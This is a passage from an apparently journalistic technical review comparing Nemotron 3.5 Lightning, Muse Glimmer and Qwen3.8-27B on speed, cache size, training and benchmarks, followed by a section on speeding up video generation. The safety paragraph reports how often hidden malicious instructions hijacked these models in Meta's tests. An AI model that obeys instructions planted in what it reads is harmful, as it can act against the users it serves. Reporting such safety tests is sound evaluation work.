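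An agent's text only grows at the end, so the program running the model can save time by reusing its earlier work, but Mamba-2 layers limit where it can resume. An attention cache stores a separate entry for each token and lets the program resume from any point, while a Mamba state mixes all the tokens together, so the program can resume only where it saved a copy. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, these copies are so large that vLLM normally keeps them thousands of tokens apart. With speculative decoding on, the model may then have to reprocess thousands of tokens before it can continue. Nvidia added an option to keep an extra copy near the end of the text, which can reduce the reprocessing to 16 tokens.

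Drafting also adds work here. The number of drafted tokens the model will accept can't be known in advance, so the program used to save a state after each one. vLLM (2026) now uses a method called ReplaySSM for Lightning, which saves the state less often and reconstructs it from the most recent tokens when needed. On the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, running on a data-centre chip, Nvidia measured a gain of about 5% to 6% in total speed.

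Lightning has room for a million tokens but may not reason well about all of them. Its NVFP4 version scored 90.8% on the million-token version of RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts planted in a long text. It scored only 50% on AA-LCR, which requires reasoning across real documents totalling about 100,000 tokens. Users can reasonably expect it to find a line in a huge log file, but they have less reason to trust the conclusions it draws from a stack of contracts. Morishige hadn't yet tested the model on a text that filled the context.

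### Training, data and licence

Nvidia started with the base version of Nemotron 3 Nano, which had already trained on 25 trillion tokens, and made Lightning by training it on another trillion by distillation from Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. At each position in the text, the larger model assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens, and Lightning learned to reproduce the 128 highest. A small model learns more from these probabilities than from the actual next token alone, because it also learns which alternatives were plausible. Nvidia gave the actual next token a 10% weight in training so that Lightning would still learn rare tokens.

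Nvidia trained the model on a further 21 billion tokens, using texts up to a million tokens long. It then fine-tuned the model on worked examples, many written by other AI models, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check. The method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above average. The tasks included mathematics, coding, using tools over several steps and producing output in a fixed structure.

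Nvidia's model card gives the training total as "more than 20 trillion tokens" and says that pretraining used an NVFP4 recipe, which does much of the training arithmetic in four bits. This is faster than training in 16 bits and converting the model only at the end. It isn't clear which part of the training used the recipe. The later technical report doesn't mention it in its section on pretraining, and the Nano report describes a 16-bit model that Nvidia converted to FP8 after training. The recipe may apply only to the trillion tokens of distillation.

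Much of the training data is public. The model card lists about 12 trillion tokens of Nvidia's own pretraining datasets, three quarters of them English text from the web. Nvidia trained Lightning on far more tokens, so some text must have come from other sources or been repeated. The coding dataset Nvidia released with the model, Nemotron-RL-Agentic-Terminal-Pivot, comes from the reinforcement-learning stage.

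Nobody outside Nvidia could reproduce the model exactly, because some datasets remain private, including coding tasks from HackerRank and Mercor and web search training data that involved Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Anyone who wants the full code, mathematics and multilingual datasets has to apply for access.

The licence, OpenMDW-1.1, allows commercial use. Companies can train Lightning further and publish the result, as Fastino Labs did with versions for finance and healthcare. According to Fastino's announcement, which Morishige cites, the finance version scored 59.2% on FinQA, a test on company financial reports, compared with 15.9% for the original. This gap suggests that the original is a poor choice for specialised financial work without fine-tuning.

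### The claim of four times the output speed

Nvidia claims "up to 4x output speed of similar-sized models" while discussing Lightning's results on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The claim therefore probably refers to speeds on cloud services, not PCs. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured nearly 670 tokens per second for Lightning on DeepInfra's cloud service, more than eight times its speed on a DGX Spark without drafting.

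On the DGX Spark, Lightning's lead depends almost entirely on the model it is up against:

| Compared with | Active parameters | Lightning's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 31 billion | 11.6 times |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 6.8 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 6.4 times |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3 billion | About 1.3 times |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3 billion | About 1.04 times |

Nvidia's figure is too low for the dense models and much too high for Qwen3.6-35B. The 4% difference for Qwen3.6-35B is not meaningful because the test settings differed. Nano has the same layers as Lightning, so something else must explain Lightning's lead over it, perhaps the way Nvidia quantized each file.

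On a busy server, one MoE model can still have several times the throughput of another. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports 3.3 times the throughput of Qwen3-30B-A3B on an H200 data-centre chip, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 16,000. Both models have about 3 billion active parameters. With texts this long, a model with a small KV cache reads less data for each token and can serve more requests at once. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), an overview of the model family, gives higher throughput as the reason for using so few attention layers.

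One person asking short questions on a PC gets hardly any of this benefit, but Lightning starts answering quickly. In Morishige's single-request tests, its first token appeared after 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for Muse Glimmer.

### The PinchBench result

PinchBench tests models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on everyday jobs such as sorting email, researching a topic or writing a short program. Automatic checks, another AI model or both grade the results. Nvidia reports that Lightning completed 10,000 PinchBench tasks 30% faster than Qwen3.6 35B, with similar accuracy (86% for Lightning).

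The accuracy figure is slightly high. Nvidia has published four other PinchBench scores for Lightning, two for the 16-bit version and two for NVFP4, and they range from 83.4% to 85.4%. With that much variation between runs, a difference of one or two points from another model would mean little.

The time saving is harder to assess because Nvidia doesn't name the hardware or say how many tasks ran at once. Lightning writes about 7,100 tokens per PinchBench task, which would take a DGX Spark about a minute and a half. At that rate, writing the answers to 10,000 tasks one after another would take more than ten days, so Nvidia most likely ran many tasks at once on faster machines.

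Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard*, attributes the 30% to faster output. Faster output can't explain a gain for a single user on a DGX Spark, where the two models generate text at nearly the same speed. Any gain there would have to come from writing fewer tokens, reading prompts faster or making fewer mistakes. Morishige suspects that Nvidia's training for particular agent programs is responsible but didn't test this. Nvidia's technical post also credits "token efficiency" without giving the number of tokens Qwen3.6 35B used.

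Even where Lightning writes four times as fast, total time could fall by much less, since an agent also waits for tools and for the model to read prompts. If "30% faster" means 30% less total time, and only the writing sped up, then writing must have taken 40% of the total time with the slower model.

### Scores on other tests

Nvidia tested Lightning in the same evaluation framework as Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has four times as many parameters in total and per token. The scores below are percentages for the NVFP4 versions. The last column assumes Morishige's speed of 79.59 tokens per second and excludes time for tools and reading prompts.

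| Test | Lightning | Super | Tokens Lightning writes per task | Writing time on a DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2 | 71.1 | 23,400 | 5 minutes |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 22.1 | 62.8 | 69,500 | 15 minutes |
| τ²-bench Telecom (customer service) | 61.0 | 73.2 | 7,100 | 1.5 minutes |
| τ³-bench Banking (customer service) | 9.5 | 17.8 | 18,000 | 4 minutes |
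| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.4 | 89.9 | 14,400 | 3 minutes |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 10.7 | 31.4 | 27,300 | 6 minutes |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 50.0 | 67.7 | 7,400 | 1.5 minutes |

Lightning fixes about half of the software bugs but completes fewer than a quarter of the command-line tasks, which often need a long plan. These results fit its intended role of carrying out steps that a larger model has planned.

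It is also relatively weak on facts. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer about 31% of the time and otherwise gave no definite answer. An agent that needs facts should therefore look them up with a tool.

Artificial Analysis's test results were close to Nvidia's. Lightning scored 24% on Terminal-Bench, more than three times Nano's 7% and almost as high as gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. On GDPval-AA, which compares models on realistic office work, Lightning scored higher than gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super. Nano and Lightning have the same layers, so the improvement on Terminal-Bench must come from the new training.

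Artificial Analysis gave Lightning 24 on its Intelligence Index at launch. Its later page, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, lists a score of 6. The company appears to have changed the scale in between, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse. But the later score is below the median of 8 for comparable models, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of Lightning's accuracy as "leading".

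### Long reasoning and repeated tool calls

Lightning writes out its reasoning before answering, and the reasoning counts toward the same token limit as the answer. Morishige found that with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Lightning ran out of tokens on three tasks before it could begin an answer. One of these tasks was to write a small Python function that converts text such as "1h30m" into seconds. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, close to the one in Nvidia's sample code, Lightning wrote that function and four others correctly, passing all 49 checks, while Nano got only three of the five functions right.

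The extra reasoning also takes time. Lightning used 1,402 tokens to produce an answer of at most 50 characters, while Nano used 385. At 79.59 tokens per second, Lightning's answer takes nearly 18 seconds. More reasoning doesn't always help, either. When asked to summarise a text and keep its six proper nouns, Lightning wrote over 20,000 characters of reasoning and left out all six.

Morishige also asked for the same daily report template several times to check whether its structure changed, which would matter to anyone feeding the output into another program.

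| Model and settings | Consistent results | Time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning, 4,096-token limit | 0 of 5 | 53 seconds |
| Lightning, 16,000-token limit | 10 of 15 | 34 to 207 seconds |
| Lightning, reasoning off | 1 of 5 | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 4,096-token limit | 5 of 5 | 12 to 40 seconds |

With reasoning turned off, Lightning was fast but stopped following the rules in a long set of instructions. Morishige found no setting in between. Nvidia's sample code for its hosted version does set a separate limit on reasoning, but at 16,384 tokens, the same as the limit for the whole response. If the response limit includes reasoning, as it usually does, a developer who copies these values could still get an empty answer. A lower reasoning limit would leave some tokens for the answer.

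Lightning may not be especially wordy compared with other models. It wrote 77.8 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, almost exactly the median for its group. A developer replacing Nano should still raise the token limit first.

A more serious fault appeared when Morishige used a setting that forces the model to call a tool. Lightning requested the same weather report 159 times, stopping only when it reached the 4,096-token limit after 54 seconds. Nano made the same request 150 times, so the cause may be how Nemotron models work with the part of vLLM that interprets tool calls, rather than anything new in Lightning. With the same setting, Muse Glimmer and Gemma4-31B made no calls. If a tool sends messages or places orders, a program that uses this setting needs its own limit on repeated calls.

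Lightning handled tools well when calling them was optional. It passed all five basic tests, including a question that needed no tool, and repaired a small program in which 5 of 12 checks were failing. With 40 tools available, it picked the right one for five of six requests. For the sixth, a job to run every morning at nine, it listed the files in a folder instead of setting up a schedule. Morishige ran most of these tests only once, so the results are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur.

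### Later Nemotron models

In October 2026, Nvidia added the speech model Transcribe and the two Bolt models to the 3.5 generation and published its technical report on Nemotron 3.5 Super. Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and also accepts images and video. Its NVFP4 file is 75 GB, so it fits in the DGX Spark's 128 GB of memory. DGX Spark owners can choose Super for its much better scores or Lightning for its speed, which should be several times as high because Lightning has a quarter as many active parameters.

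On 1 December Nvidia announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, an open model for quick choices by agents and applications, such as which action to take next. It could take over some of the frequent, narrow tasks that Nvidia now recommends Lightning for. The same day, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, which has a new architecture and is due in early 2027. Nvidia promises it will generate tokens five times as fast, but as with Lightning's "up to 4x", what that figure means will depend on which models Nvidia compares it with.

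## Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B: what the single-card models can do

Nvidia recommends Meta's Muse Glimmer and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B for a single RTX 5090. Unlike Lightning, both are dense models, so they generate text more slowly on the same machine. In August, both scored well above Lightning on answer quality.

### How the two models are built

*Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the llama.cpp version, lists 29.6 billion parameters, about 1.8 billion of them in an image encoder. Meta distilled the model from Muse Spark, a larger model it offers only through the cloud.

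Muse Glimmer has 52 layers, in a pattern of three local attention layers and one global layer that repeats 13 times. A token can draw only on the last 2,048 tokens in a local layer, but on the whole text in a global layer. Only the local layers encode the distance between tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), this combination keeps track of word order nearby and preserves information from anywhere in the text.

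Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 64 layers, with three Gated DeltaNet layers before each attention layer. Like Lightning's Mamba-2 layers, a DeltaNet layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text. Before storing a new value under a key, it subtracts part of the value already stored there, so newer information replaces older information instead of being added to it.

Both models accept text and images. Qwen3.8-27B also handles videos up to about an hour long. Meta didn't optimise Muse Glimmer for video. The model treats a video as separate frames, normally two per second and at most 96, so the frames are further apart in clips longer than 48 seconds.

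Meta and Qwen reveal little about how they trained these models, while Nvidia disclosed far more about Lightning. Meta lists its sources as public data, third-party data and information from its own products and services, in more than 100 languages. Qwen describes the architecture in detail but not the training data.

### How much text fits on a 32 GB card

In Muse Glimmer, only the 13 global layers have a cache that keeps growing. Each stores two keys and two values of 128 numbers per token, for a total of about 13 KB per token across the 13 layers in 16 bits. Qwen3.8-27B has 16 attention layers, each with four keys and four values of 256 numbers, for a total of about 66 KB per token. The table uses these dimensions and the Q4_K_M version of each model.

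| | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | 16.8 GB | About 16.5 GB |
| Full context | 131,072 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| 16-bit cache at full context | 1.8 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Total | 18.6 GB | 33.7 GB |
| Total with an 8-bit cache | 17.7 GB | 25.1 GB |

Muse Glimmer therefore fits easily with its full context. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the same minimum of about 1.8 GB for the cache and also concludes that the full context fits on an RTX 5090. Morishige's memory measurements on a DGX Spark imply slightly more, about 2.2 GB. Adding Meta's compressed image encoder and drafter brings the calculated total to 21.6 GB. Meta measured 233 tokens per second with that drafter on an RTX 5090 in llama.cpp, so Nvidia's "over 200" doesn't depend on NVFP4, although LMSYS's slower Q4_K_M result had suggested that it did.

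Qwen3.8-27B doesn't quite fit on the card with its full context and a 16-bit cache. With 2 GB set aside for the display and the program, the card has room for roughly 200,000 tokens. An 8-bit cache makes the full context fit. Qwen says users can extend the context to a million tokens, but a 16-bit cache for that would take about 66 GB.

Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* gives a much smaller difference in cache size, with 52 KiB per token for Muse Glimmer and 64 KiB for Qwen3.6-27B. The Muse Glimmer figure matches a count of all 52 layers, but the caches of the 39 local layers stop growing after 2,048 tokens. So for long texts, Qwen3.6-27B's cache is closer to five times the size of Muse Glimmer's.

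One of Meta's example commands can leave users with less context than they expect. It sets a total context of 131,072 tokens and allows four simultaneous requests. llama.cpp divides the total among them, so each request gets only 32,768 tokens. If the model runs out of context while still reasoning, the user gets no answer and no error message. Giving all four requests the full context takes about 7.3 GB of cache, which still fits on the card.

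### Licences, safety tests and the House report

Both models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modified versions. FriendliAI reproduces the licence entry from Qwen's original model card. Meta released its earlier open models under its own, more restrictive Llama licences. People who try Muse Glimmer on Nvidia's hosted service must also accept Nvidia's terms, according to NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*.

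Meta tested Muse Glimmer for biological and chemical risks and rated them "moderate or lower". The model scored about as well as others of its size on tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory work, but below Kimi K3, a much larger open model. Meta gave the same rating for cyberattacks and loss of control but inferred it from Muse Spark's rating, reasoning that Muse Glimmer is generally weaker.

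The more worrying result for agents is that 28% of attacks succeeded when malicious instructions were hidden in material Muse Glimmer read. Meta reports 40% for Qwen3.6-27B. It recommends that developers add their own safeguards, such as asking a person to confirm irreversible actions. The model card for Qwen3.8-27B reports no safety tests.

Qwen's Chinese origin may matter to some American companies. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open models by American firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the chairs call this use a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If the government did so, contractors might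 also have to avoid products built on Qwen, such as Perplexity's Portable Computer. Muse Glimmer would be an American alternative with the same licence, though it is a weaker model.

### How good the answers are

The best independent comparison is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The company has made the index much harder since August, so scores in different columns are not comparable.

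| Model and reasoning setting | Summer 2026 index | Version 5, since October |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, high | 35 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 35 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, highest | 52 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 66 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | – | 57 |

The newer scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*, *Qwen3.8 27B* and *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap to the best cloud models may now be larger. Even with reasoning turned off, Qwen3.8-27B matched or beat Muse Glimmer. Qubrid's *Qwen3.8 27B Benchmarks* gives the summer score for that setting.

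To get its higher score on version 5, Qwen3.8-27B produced 128 million tokens across all the tests, compared with Muse Glimmer's 39.5 million. Its average task took 28.8 minutes on cloud services at 64 tokens per second, which implies about 110,000 tokens. An RTX 5090 would need about 14 minutes to write that much at Nvidia's 131 tokens per second, and a DGX Spark without drafting would need about two and a half hours. Setting reasoning to "low" reduces Qwen3.8-27B's score from 20 to 16. Qwen warns that this setting can also make an agent's job take longer, because the model makes more mistakes and has to retry. Muse Glimmer has four reasoning levels, but users can't turn reasoning off.

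Muse Glimmer is better at using tools than at office work. Artificial Analysis scored it at 24% on τ³-Banking, a customer-service test, and Qwen3.6-27B at 17%. On GDPval-AA, which compares models on realistic office tasks, Muse Glimmer scored 953, below Qwen3.6-27B's 1,141 and the human baseline of 1,000. It is also poor at recognising what it doesn't know. In a test of factual knowledge, when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 82% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 49% for Qwen3.6-27B.

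Meta and Qwen have published more detailed results, shown here in percent. The two columns for Qwen3.6-27B show how much scores for the same model can differ between the two companies.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6-27B, from Meta | Qwen3.6-27B, from Qwen | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.7 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
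| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 65.9 | 75.6 | 63.9 | 84.3 | 72.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 77.0 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.5 | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 22.0 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (reading documents) | 75.8 | 77.8 | 89.4 | 91.1 | 86.6 |

Meta tested Muse Glimmer with high reasoning. For SWE-bench Pro, Qwen ran its models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, with a temperature (the setting for randomness) of 1.0 and a context of 256,000 tokens. Qwen also corrected faulty tasks and says it retested the other models, except Claude Opus 4.6. But Qwen most likely copied the Muse Glimmer scores that appear in both its table and Meta's, because they are all identical and Muse Glimmer's standard context is only half as long as the one Qwen specifies.

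This makes some of the gaps unreliable. On OmniDocBench, Qwen3.8-27B appears to lead Muse Glimmer by 15 points, but Qwen scored its older model almost 12 points higher than Meta did, so most of that lead could come from different test settings. The 21-point lead on Terminal-Bench is more convincing, because the two companies' scores for the older model differ by less than three points. Artificial Analysis gives nearly the same Terminal-Bench scores as Meta for Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.6-27B, at 52% and 61%. All the scores for Qwen3.8-27B in the table are Qwen's own.

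Roboflow's *Muse Glimmer 30B vs Qwen3.8 27B* compares the two new models on images. Qwen did much better at locating objects, scoring 65.7 to Muse Glimmer's 41.0, and had smaller leads in reasoning and identification. Muse Glimmer was slightly better at counting and faster, taking 10.6 seconds per image compared with Qwen's 18.

The four-bit files people run on a graphics card may score slightly lower than these results. Meta reports an average loss of 1.0% for its 17 GB version and 0.2% for its 20 GB version. FriendliAI checked that a compressed version of Qwen3.8-27B wrote coherent, correct text but didn't benchmark it against the original.

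### Nvidia's phrase "frontier quality"

Nvidia used the phrase on 14 August to promote Qwen3.8-27B for coding. The model did unusually well for its size that month. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that it tied with OpenAI's cloud model GPT-5.6 Luna. It was one point behind two much larger open models, GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion).

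The best cloud models were still well ahead. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66, Claude Opus 5 at 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. On version 5, Qwen3.8-27B has about a third of GPT-6 Astra's score. Most of that version uses private test data, which developers can't easily train on. The wider gap could mean that Qwen was trained heavily for the older public tests, or that those tests had become too easy to separate good models from the best.

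Qwen's coding results don't establish frontier quality either. Claude Opus 4.6, the cloud model in its table, was already several versions old, but it still scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B on Terminal-Bench and on NL2Repo-Bench, a test of writing whole software projects, where it led by 47.6% to 42.3%. Qwen3.8-27B's lead on SWE-bench Pro isn't a fair comparison, since Qwen used Anthropic's published score for Opus instead of retesting it on the corrected tasks. Qwen3.8-27B also won on QwenSWEBench by 79.0% to 63.8%, but Qwen designed that test. "Frontier quality" was an exaggeration, although Qwen3.8-27B was very strong for a model that runs on one gaming card.

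### Whether dense models fail less often

Nvidia argues that Muse Glimmer suits agents because it is a dense model. It has no experts to choose between, which Nvidia claims leads to "predictable latency, and fewer failure modes".

There is some evidence that Muse Glimmer's latency is predictable. In Morishige's tests with eight simultaneous requests, its speed per user fell much less than Lightning's, though Lightning was still faster. With one user and no drafting, an MoE model's speed should also be steady, because it normally uses the same number of experts for every token. Drafting makes a dense model's speed less predictable because it then depends on the task.

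Nvidia offers no data to support the claim of "fewer failure modes". Muse Glimmer beat Lightning 35 to 24 on the August index, but it uses ten times as many parameters per token and was trained differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of routing. A fair test would train a dense model and an MoE model on the same data, with equal computation per token, and count how often each fails.

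Existing results don't suggest that MoE routing makes agents unreliable. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Qwen3.8-Max, an MoE model, scored 51.3% on τ³-Banking, the highest of any model at the time. Morishige's test of forced tool calls went wrong with both Lightning and Muse Glimmer.

Nvidia doesn't apply the argument consistently. On 11 August, three hours before it promoted Muse Glimmer for "always-on" agents, Nvidia introduced Lightning, an MoE model, for the same purpose.

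## What makes video generation faster on a PC

A video model spends most of its time on arithmetic, whereas text generation on a PC is usually limited by memory bandwidth. The video model processes a whole clip at once, which can mean tens of thousands of tokens per pass. Most speed-ups therefore make the arithmetic faster or do less of it.

### From a prompt to a clip

MiniMax-H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, generates clips of 4 to 15 seconds with stereo sound. It consists of several networks that run one after another.

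A text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers that the rest of the system can use. H3's encoder is a complete language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, which is about as large as the network that makes the video but runs only once per clip.

The main network, a transformer, works on a compressed version of the video called a latent. A ten-second clip of 1344 × 768 pixels at 24 frames per second has about 750 million colour values, and its latent has 128 times fewer values. Each of H3's video tokens covers 32 × 32 pixels over about four frames. That makes 1,008 tokens for each group of frames, or roughly 60,000 for the clip. The standard test in vLLM (2026) had 58,758 tokens, including those for text and sound.

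Generation starts from a latent full of random noise. At each step, the transformer processes the whole latent together with the encoded prompt and predicts how to make it less noisy. The program applies part of that change and repeats the process, 49 times in H3's standard schedule. Decoders then turn the finished latent into frames and sound.

vLLM took 56.9 seconds to produce a ten-second clip on eight B300 data-centre chips. The 49 passes took 51.8 seconds of that, and decoding took one second.

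MiniMax has released only part of the system. The downloadable model produces video with a shorter side of 768 pixels by default. The part that regenerates the video at 2K resolution runs only on MiniMax's servers, as does the program that expands a user's request into the detailed prompt H3 works best with. A local copy may therefore give worse results than MiniMax's service.

### Why arithmetic is the limit

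H3 reads its parameters from memory only once per pass and uses them for nearly 59,000 tokens.

About 13 billion of H3's 33 billion parameters are in branches whose results the program can compute in advance. The other 20 billion each require two operations per token, which comes to about 2,350 trillion operations per pass.

Attention adds even more, because it compares every token with every other token. For n tokens, each represented by d numbers, in a model with L layers, it needs about this many operations:

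4 × n² × d × L

H3 has 50 layers and uses 5,376 numbers per token, so each pass for a ten-second clip takes about 6,050 trillion operations, including about 3,700 trillion for attention.

An RTX PRO 6000 can read 20 billion 16-bit parameters in 0.022 seconds. Nvidia's rating for the card works out to about 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, so the arithmetic takes at least 12 seconds, more than 500 times as long.

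The formula also explains why long, sharp videos are slow to make. Doubling the number of steps doubles the time. Doubling the length of the clip doubles the work done with the parameters but quadruples the work for attention. Doubling both the width and the height multiplies the parameter work by 4 and the attention work by 16.

Measured times rise less steeply than this, but still faster than the size of the clip. vLLM timed a four-step version of H3 with full attention. One pass took 0.70 seconds for a five-second clip, 1.38 for ten seconds and 2.38 for fifteen. Going from ten to fifteen seconds increased the time by 72% and the number of frames by 49%.

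Resolution had a similar effect on Cosmos 3 Nano, a larger relative of August's Cosmos 3 Edge model. PyTorchKR's *12GB GPU에서 Cosmos 3 Nano 실행* (2026), a Korean summary of Nvidia's tests, lists 849.5 seconds for a 480p clip on an RTX 5070 and 2,624.9 seconds for a 720p clip of the same length. The 720p clip had 2.3 times as many pixels per frame but took 3.1 times as long to generate.

### How much FP8 and NVFP4 help

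Nvidia says linear layers, which multiply tokens by parameters, run three to four times as fast in ComfyUI with NVFP4 as with 16-bit formats. Generating a whole clip speeds up less, because attention often stays in 16 bits.

Nvidia has published two sets of overall figures for an RTX 50 card running ComfyUI:

| Format | Speed, January 2026 | Speed, March 2026 | Memory saved (both months) |
|---|---|---|---|
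| NVFP4 | 3 times | 2.5 times | 60% |
| FP8 | 2 times | 1.7 times | 40% |

The January figures come from Nvidia, and the March figures from Fukuyama's post, *NVIDIA and ComfyUI Streamline Local AI Video Generation for Game Developers*. Neither post explains why the gains shrank. Both sets of figures include a 40% speed-up from other changes to ComfyUI. Dividing by 1.4 to remove that effect leaves speed-ups of about 1.8 to 2.1 times for NVFP4 and 1.2 to 1.4 times for FP8.

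A typical clip may see even smaller gains than these. In March Nvidia tested the video model LTX-2 at only 512 × 768 pixels, with 100 frames and 20 steps. Attention takes up a larger share of the work in bigger clips, so faster linear layers should help them less.

The claim that video generation is "up to twice as fast" also dates from January. Besides the FP8 figure in the table, Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide For LTX-2 In ComfyUI* describes the FP8 version of that model as up to twice as fast. There seems to be no August source for the claim. Nvidia's August page gives only a gain of up to 20% for LTX-2.5 and comparisons with an Apple chip for Wan-Animate-2. The 1.9-fold speed-up that Nvidia announced in September was for language models.

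Later FP8 tests showed smaller gains. On an RTX 5070, FP8 cut Cosmos 3 Nano's generation time by 11.5% to 26.6%, making it 1.13 to 1.36 times as fast. The tests covered 21 combinations of settings, each measured once. Most quality scores were close to the 16-bit model's, although Nvidia used different software to test the two versions.

On eight B300s, FP8 cut H3's generation time by 5.3% and its peak memory use by 39%. By the operation counts above, halving the time for all the linear layers would have saved about 19% of the generation time. Converting numbers between formats probably offset some of the gain, and vLLM left some sensitive layers in their original precision.

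### Fewer steps

A diffusion model normally needs many steps because each prediction is reliable only for a small change. If it removed all the noise at once, it would tend to produce a blurry average of many possible clips. Distillation trains a copy of the model, called the student, to take much larger steps.

FastH3 is a distilled version of H3 that needs 4 passes instead of 49. FastVideo, an open-source project for fast video generation, released it in August with Nuva Lab and an Nvidia research team. During training, the original H3 estimates how to make FastH3's clips more like its own. A second network, the critic, learns what FastH3's clips currently look like and produces its own estimate. The difference between the two estimates determines how FastH3 is adjusted. FastH3's clips need to resemble the kind H3 makes, but they don't have to match any particular clip.

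ComfyUI Wiki's *FastH3 Preview v1* (2026) reports that FastH3 made a 15-second clip in 47.2 seconds on one B200, a data-centre chip. That was 14.4 times as fast as the original, partly because FastH3 also uses an attention method that needs less computation.

Nvidia gives a lower figure, seven times, but doesn't name the hardware, the clip length or the software. vLLM took 56.9 seconds to generate a ten-second clip on eight B300s with the original and about 8.7 seconds with FastH3, a ratio of 6.5. vLLM doesn't calculate a speed-up from these times because the two tests used different prompts and versions of the code. None of these results is from a PC. In September Nvidia said that FastVideo setups for RTX cards and the DGX Spark were "coming soon".

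FastH3 accepts only text prompts, whereas H3 can also start from a picture or follow reference videos. ComfyUI Wiki warns that difficult motion, fine detail and some sound can be worse than in the original. When vLLM published its results, it hadn't yet compared the two models' quality on matching prompts.

FastH3 also doesn't work properly in an unmodified copy of ComfyUI, which has no code for its special attention layers, according to *FastH3 4-step (VSA, DataFree)*, the notes for a compressed version. ComfyUI users can instead add a 1.3 GB file of parameter changes to the ordinary H3. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Turbo LoRA* (2026) says this cuts the number of steps from about 20 to 4 when H3 animates between a first and a last frame. For someone already using 20 steps, denoising would be at most about five times faster, compared with about twelve times for someone starting from 49 steps.

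Many diffusion models make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, then exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. Distillation can also remove the need for the second prediction. The released H3 and the distilled LTX-2.5 make only one prediction per step, which roughly halves the computation.

### Cheaper attention

Much of the attention computation has little effect on the result, because a patch of sky in one frame rarely depends on every other patch in the clip. Sparse attention estimates which blocks of tokens are relevant to each other and skips most of the rest. FastH3 skips 90%, which would reduce the operations per pass for a ten-second clip from 6,050 trillion to about 2,720 trillion.

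Sparse attention also makes long clips faster to generate. On one B200, FastH3 took 16.2, 31.1 and 47.2 seconds to generate clips of 5, 10 and 15 seconds, so the time rose almost in proportion to the length. But the time saved was smaller than the operation count suggests. In vLLM's test on eight B300s, FastH3 generated a ten-second clip in 7.3 seconds with sparse attention and 9.8 seconds without it.

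Other methods don't require a newly trained model. vLLM ran the original H3's attention in FP8, which made it 1.21 times as fast, and separately skipped the least important parts of the calculation, which made it 1.08 times as fast. The results differed from the original clip by 0.37 and 0.09 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, where zero means identical. Users can't expect the same clip with these options on, but a large difference doesn't necessarily mean a worse video, since a tiny rounding change early on can lead to a different clip of equal quality.

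Programs can also save time by reusing results from one step in the next, because the latent often changes only slightly. LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026) combined this with sparse attention and reached up to 6.24 times the speed of Diffusers, a widely used library for diffusion models. Software improvements without any approximation accounted for a factor of up to 1.95. At the fastest setting, clips from text prompts scored 0.76 to 0.78 on SSIM, a similarity measure where 1 means identical. When H3 also received a first or last frame, the clips scored 0.85 to 0.91, presumably because the frames left less room for variation.

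### When the model doesn't fit on the card

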